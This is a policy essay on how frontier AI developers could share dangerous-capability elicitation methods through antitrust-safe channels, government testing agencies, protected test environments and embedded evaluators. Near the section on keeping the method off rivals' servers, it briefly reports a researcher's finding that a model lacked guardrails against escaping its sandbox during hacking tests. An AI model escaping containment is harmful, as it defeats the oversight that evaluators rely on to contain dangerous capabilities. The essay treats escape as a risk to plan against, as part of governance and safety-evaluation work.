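Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. They usually treat price-fixing and agreements to limit output as illegal in themselves, without looking at the justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that a court might also treat a coordinated pause as illegal in itself, since the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

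The legal risk therefore depends a good deal on what the companies do after a warning. A rival that reads the warning and decides on its own to delay a model has not agreed to anything, whereas two companies that sign a contract to stop whenever a model fails a test have made an agreement. Felstead thinks it is safer for each company to contract separately with an auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. Commitment and verification make a pause more likely to work, but they also help to prove that an agreement exists.

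A safety motive may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic when the risk is catastrophic, but a company's lawyers still have to consider years of litigation and triple damages.

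Exchanging technical details usually carries less antitrust risk than agreeing to slow development. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, their statement covered information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures. Discussing model capabilities, training investment and release dates is riskier because it can affect what competitors decide to sell and when.

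A threshold warning is hard to classify as either technical or commercial information. Even a short summary reveals what an unreleased model can do, and an elicitation method is technical but may also be valuable product research. A clean team would help in both cases by keeping the information from the people who plan products and set release dates. The developer giving the warning should also leave out its launch date and let each recipient decide how to respond.

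Developers that cooperate risk a lawsuit, whatever its merits. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. Their case relies largely on public statements the companies' leaders made on 12 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The alleged agreement concerns a slowdown rather than an exchange of test methods.

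*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. An exemption would take the conduct outside antitrust law. A safe harbour is usually narrower and protects companies from liability only if they meet set conditions. Agency guidance is weaker still, because it explains what the agencies intend to prosecute but doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already provides some protection, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* calls it only partial.

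Enforcers have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that combining one with regulation sounded like "moat-digging", meaning a way to keep new competitors out. Hanley and Rao call the companies' request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance or Justice Department letters reviewing specific plans. The agencies are already updating their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, according to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026).

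A safe harbour would make companies more willing to warn each other, but it would not limit spillover by itself, and could increase it if lawyers who once advised sending a summary now approved the full report. Lawmakers could counter this by attaching conditions to the protection. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes this kind of bargain, in which companies that claim protection must regularly release open-weight models. A safe harbour for threshold warnings could instead require a clean team, access logs and a sealed record of the recipient's earlier methods. An inspector can check whether a company has these much more easily than whether an engineer has reused an idea.

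## Sending the method to government alone

Access logs, audits and separated teams are all ways to control a rival that already has the method. A developer could instead keep the method from rivals by giving it only to a government agency, which would test the other developers' models itself. Each rival would learn whether its own model is dangerous, but not how the agency found out.

### How the route would work

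In the bug-repair example, the developer sends the agency everything down to level 6: the prompts, the scaffold, the 3,000 annotated repairs, the 200 test bugs and the fine-tuned model. The agency repeats the test to check that the model repairs 140 bugs. It then gets access to two rivals' models, fine-tunes a copy of each on the same examples and runs the same test. Rival A's model repairs 150 bugs and Rival B's repairs 95.

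The agency tells Rival A that its model has crossed the threshold and gives it a week to tighten security and limit the model to vetted customers. It tells Rival B that its model stayed below the threshold in this test and that it must submit its next model before release. The agency doesn't tell either company about the annotated repairs or the other's result.

Rival A is less likely to miss the capability than if it had received only a summary, because the agency used a method known to work on at least one model. Rival A also has less reason to suspect a trick, since the agency has no product to launch.

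Rival B's result is less certain, because a method built for one developer's model may work poorly on another's. If the borrowed method has a 70% chance of revealing the capability, and the starting odds are again even, the earlier calculation for weak tests gives about a 23% chance that Rival B's model has the capability despite the negative result.

To reduce that, the agency would have to adapt the method to Rival B's model, which takes much the same skill as developing the method did.

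The agency must also decide how much of the result to pass on. If Rival A learns that its model repaired 150 bugs when its own engineers had managed only 100 with it, it can tell roughly how much the method adds. A pass or fail reveals less. But a company that has to turn customers away may want to dispute the result, and it can't easily challenge a test it isn't allowed to see. An independent expert could hear the appeal, read the method, and tell the company only whether the agency ran the test properly.

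### A coordinator that doesn't want the method

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* describes an American office that could handle the first step. This coordinator would receive reports, sort them by type of danger and pass the important ones to working groups, each led by an agency that knows the subject. The Department of Energy might lead on nuclear weapons, for example. The proposal also recommends reporting deadlines, and cites an American law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack.

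The office would cost about $8 million a year. Of that, $6 million would pay for 15 staff, $1.5 million for computer systems, and the rest for outreach and training. The estimate is adapted from the budget of a federal team that manages software vulnerabilities, and assumes 100 to 1,000 reports a year.

That is between 7 and 67 reports per staff member. At 67 reports, one person could spend about three and a half working days on each. This may be enough time to judge how serious a report is and who should see it, but not to repeat an elicitation experiment.

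Someone else would therefore have to do the testing. The proposal recommends that Congress pay for the government to develop its own ability to evaluate models, so that it doesn't depend entirely on what companies tell it. But the proposal also advises agencies to avoid gathering insights into how to achieve a capability. Following that advice should make companies more willing to report, but it would leave the government's testers without the method they need to test other developers' models.

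The conflict is easy to miss in the proposal's hypothetical biological case. Researchers discover that an AI design tool can produce plausible pathogens, and the Defense Department checks the finding in a laboratory without needing to know how they elicited the designs. But to find out whether a second company's tool has the same ability, the department would need the researchers' scaffold and fine-tuning, or would have to develop its own.

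The advice makes more sense if it applies only to the coordinator. The coordinator could send a report to a whole working group at once, and the groups would include private companies, so any method in the report might go straight to a rival. The coordinator can sort reports using levels 1 to 4. A separate government laboratory could hold levels 5 and 6, under the proposal's stricter rule against passing such insights to any private company.

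### Dividing the method within government

Kolt and colleagues propose "differential disclosure", in which governments, other developers and experts receive different information. A developer could also tell only some agencies about a dangerous capability. A cybersecurity agency might receive findings about hacking, and a biosecurity agency might receive findings about biology.

Sending the method to fewer agencies reduces the risk of a leak. If each agency has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% with ten agencies and 4% with two.

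Government-only routing would require moving the scaffolding and fine-tuning details in their biosecurity examples to the category that only officials see.

Kolt and colleagues set four requirements for government recipients, and each has a particular meaning for an agency that holds an elicitation method:

- Information security is the ability to protect sensitive material. Here that includes the test items and every fine-tuned copy of a model, as well as the written method.
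- Technical competence means understanding a report and drawing the right conclusions. The agency would need people who can adapt a method when it fails on a new model.
- Governance capacity covers both resources and legal authority. An agency without authority can find a danger in a rival's model but can only ask the rival to do something about it.
- Independence means having reason to act impartially. The agency must test a favoured company as hard as an unpopular one.

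When Kolt and colleagues wrote in 2024, they thought governments would still have to develop this combination of qualities.

### What existing channels can do

No existing channel was created for this route, but several could carry out parts of it.

| Channel | Can it get the method? | Can it test a rival's model? | Can it make the rival act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US testing centre (CAISSI) | If the developer agrees | Yes, by agreement with five developers | Not itself, though its parent department can impose export controls |
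| UK AI Security Institute | If the developer agrees | If the rival agrees | No |
| EU AI Office | It can demand information | Yes, for models on the EU market | Yes |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | It receives summaries and incident reports | No | No |

The American centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and by October 2026 was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In May 2026 it agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements and renegotiated them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree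 to let US government test AI models*.

By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies may join the tests. So it already has the kind of access it would need to try one developer's method on another's model. NIST's announcement says that the agreements support information-sharing and voluntary product improvements, but doesn't say whether the centre may reuse a method or what it may tell other companies. Because the agreements are voluntary, a company could decline to hand over its method.

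Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, added a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before "trusted partners", such as infrastructure companies, receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Testers could use that time to run one developer's method on another developer's model. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September, so outsiders couldn't tell how it treated elicitation methods.

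The centre can't order a company to restrict a model, but its parent, the Commerce Department, can impose export controls. Mitchell reports in *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns* that the department imposed them on new Anthropic models in 2026 because of concerns about hacking, then lifted them about two weeks later. Anthropic said that the centre's researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. The episode shows that the government can act quickly against a model it considers dangerous. It also gives a developer a reason to hesitate before reporting a finding, since the government may restrict that developer's own product first.

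The EU's AI Office comes closest to having the legal powers this route needs. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. These powers took effect in August 2026 under the Act's timetable. Officials must protect trade secrets, so they couldn't simply forward one company's method to another. But the Act mainly covers models on the European market and may not apply to one that an American developer uses only internally.

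The British institute is not a regulator and depends on developers' cooperation. It may still be better equipped than the American centre to use a method, because it has a much larger budget and does its own research on elicitation.

California's SB 53 requires developers to report some risks to the state, but its rules are poorly suited to threshold findings. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. Frontier developers must also report a "critical safety incident", such as an injury caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A high score in a planned test usually wouldn't qualify, so the state might first learn of it from a quarterly summary. The state may share incident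 reports with the federal government and other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The law doesn't give the office power to test a rival's model.

### Keeping the method off a rival's servers

An agency that tests a rival's closed model over the internet has the same problem as an outside evaluator, because the method could end up in the rival's logs. Encryption protects each prompt in transit, but the rival's server normally has to decrypt the prompt before the model can process it.

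The bug-repair test could take up to 2,000 runs, with ten attempts at each of 200 bugs. Every run would contain the instruction to diagnose the bug first, followed by output from the debugger and from the search engine for past repairs. To fine-tune the model, the agency would also have to upload all 3,000 annotated examples. The rival would then have nearly everything in level 6, including a copy of its own model with the dangerous capability.

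A protected test environment has to block each of these leaks:

| Source of the leak | What the rival could learn | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of prompts and tool output | The prompts, tools and test items | Run the test on machines the rival can't read |
| Uploaded fine-tuning examples | Often the costliest part of the method | Keep them encrypted and delete them afterwards |
| The fine-tuned copy of the model | The capability itself | Delete the copy and have someone confirm it |
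| Bills and usage records | The inference budget | Charge a flat fee or report only a rounded total |
| Error reports and saved memory files | Fragments of the scaffold or prompts | Switch off automatic reports and erase the machines |

The easiest protection is a promise from the rival to keep no logs, but the agency would have trouble checking it. The rival could instead give the agency a copy of its model to run on government computers. This would protect the method but expose the model's files, which are among the rival's most valuable property. The rival would also have to supply the software that runs the model, and the agency would need enough suitable chips.

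A third possibility is confidential computing, which uses computers that encrypt data even while processing it. The rival loads its encrypted model, the agency loads the encrypted method, and the hardware issues a signed record of which software is running. If the system works as intended, neither side can read the other's files. Both still have to trust the chip's maker, and somebody has to inspect the software for hidden ways to copy data out.

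Some work on this problem has begun. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the American centre joined the nonprofit OpenMined in March 2026 to develop ways of evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential. The centre's agreements with developers also allow testing in classified environments, but this doesn't keep the method secret if the prompts still go to the rival's servers.

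The environment also has to contain the model. A hacking test gives a capable model tools and asks it to break into systems, so a mistake in the set-up could let it reach real networks. Khanna (2026), a letter to the Commerce Department from a Democratic member of Congress, quotes a researcher who found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had no guardrails to stop it from "escaping the sandbox", the sealed environment meant to hold it. This comes from one researcher's tests, but an agency that has fine-tuned a model to be more dangerous should plan for an escape.

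### Leaks and the power to act

The earlier estimate of months without safeguards can show how much a leak would matter. In that estimate, a rival would reach the capability unaided in month 9 of 12, and with a summary, the expected time without safeguards was two months.

Suppose that a rival the agency has tested gains one month from the bare result, but gains the full four if the method leaks to it. If ℓ is the chance of a leak and p is the chance that the rival pauses, then:

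expected months = (4 + 3ℓ)(1 − p)

The government route does better than the developer's own summary if the result is below two months:

| Chance that the method leaks to the rival | Chance of a pause needed to do better than a summary |
|---|---|
| 0 | Above 50% |
| 10% | Above 53% |
| 20% | Above 57% |
| 50% | Above 64% |

An agency that can order a pause should manage this even if it sometimes leaks. An agency that can only ask for one may do no better than a warning from a competitor, and the risk of a leak then makes this route worse than sending a summary. The example assumes that a leak reaches only one rival, though. A thief who copied the agency's files might get several developers' methods at once, and a foreign government could pass them to companies that no one had meant to warn.

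Staff who leave the agency can also take their knowledge of the method with them, and the agency will probably lose some staff to developers if it pays less than they do. It could ask departing staff to accept the same period of separation as a clean team, though a very long period would make the agency's jobs harder to fill.

Hiring from industry causes a different problem. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to lead the American centre in 2026. The administration pushed him out after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government at the time. No one has suggested that he leaked anything. But if past work for a developer disqualifies people, the agency can't hire many of those who know how to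 elicit a capability.

### Whether the agency can do the work

The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. The proposed coordinator would need $8 million just to sort reports, without testing any models. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and in November 2026 the centre still had no permanent director. The head of NIST was doing the job as well as his own.

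The centre's past evaluations show that it can test models, but outsiders have had little chance to judge its recent work. In June 2026 officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. An agency can keep a method secret and still publish how many models it tested, how often its results changed when it tried harder, and how long each test took. Without such figures, a rival would struggle to judge how much to trust a result.

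A shortage of staff also causes delay. If the agency takes three months to test five models, the last company in the queue may have had a model with the capability and no safeguards for most of that time. The agency could reduce the harm by sending every developer a short notice on the first day and individual results later. The notice would reveal that the capability had been found, but rivals would probably infer that anyway once the agency asked to test all their models for it.

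### Favouring a national champion

A government may want one of its own companies to win, or want the capability for itself. An official could pass the method to a favoured developer, test that developer less thoroughly, or give it longer to respond. Even if no official does this, a company that expects unfair treatment will be reluctant to hand over its best methods.

Several events in 2026 would give American developers reason to worry. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that officials at the centre were asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House. Some critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that closeness to the president could bring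 the centre influence and money. An agency with the president's support might well find it easier to make companies act.

Political officials have already played a large part in one decision about a dangerous model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that when the government was considering access to Anthropic's models, Fall held technical meetings with the company, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access. They may have been right, but a rival deciding whether to trust the agency would want to know whether its testers or political officials made the final decision.

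Another weakness of the new process for testing hacking ability is that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, so a method that makes a model better at hacking could be useful to it. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards independently. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and don't depend on money from AI developers.

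One of these centres could also hold elicitation methods and run the tests, while the agency decides what each company must do. That would separate the people who know the method from the officials who might favour a company. The tests still wouldn't be fully independent of the government, because it sponsors the centres' work.

### Developers in other countries

If a Chinese developer has released a model's weights, an American agency can test the model without sending prompts to the developer's servers. But the agency can't require the developer to add safeguards, and copies already downloaded will stay in use whatever the developer decides. The agency may be unable to test a closed foreign model safely.

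Governments could share the method with each other so that each could test its own companies' models. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers what the British and American AI safety institutes should share with an international network of similar bodies. She puts detailed evaluation methods, including ways to elicit dangerous capabilities, in a "gray area" to be decided case by case. She thinks results from unreleased models need more protection, and that the institutes shouldn't share them with the whole network by default, though they might share them with a trusted ally. Leaked results could point competitors towards research they had not thought promising.

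She also warns that companies may stop cooperating if an institute shares their information too widely. This is a particular danger for the American and British institutes, because both depend on voluntary access. A developer might let the US government use its method on an American rival, but refuse to share it if another government could use it on behalf of that country's own companies.

The institutes could share testing software more freely, since Thurnherr sees little risk in sharing it. If they all used the same software, one government could describe a set of tasks and a threshold, and another could develop its own method to reach that threshold. The second government might fail to elicit the capability, but it wouldn't have received the first developer's method.

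### Evaluators inside the companies

The method could also stay with an outside evaluator. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to having them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same for his company.

An evaluator who works inside a company could watch its staff develop a method instead of relying on a report written afterwards. If the same organisation had evaluators at two companies, it could use a method from one to test the other's model. Developers might trust that organisation more than a government agency, particularly if they feared political favouritism.

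The companies' contracts would have to permit this, because confidentiality agreements usually exist to stop an evaluator from using one client's secrets at another. The contracts would also have to let the evaluator report a threshold result without first getting permission from the company's lawyers. Even in the rival's offices, the evaluator would still need a machine that the rival's engineers couldn't read.

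An embedded evaluator has no authority to make a company pause, but it could keep the method to itself and send a government agency only the results, such as "Company A's model has crossed the threshold and Company B's has not". The agency could then act without holding anything that would help a rival build the capability. To check the evaluator's work, the agency could send a cleared inspector to watch a test on site.
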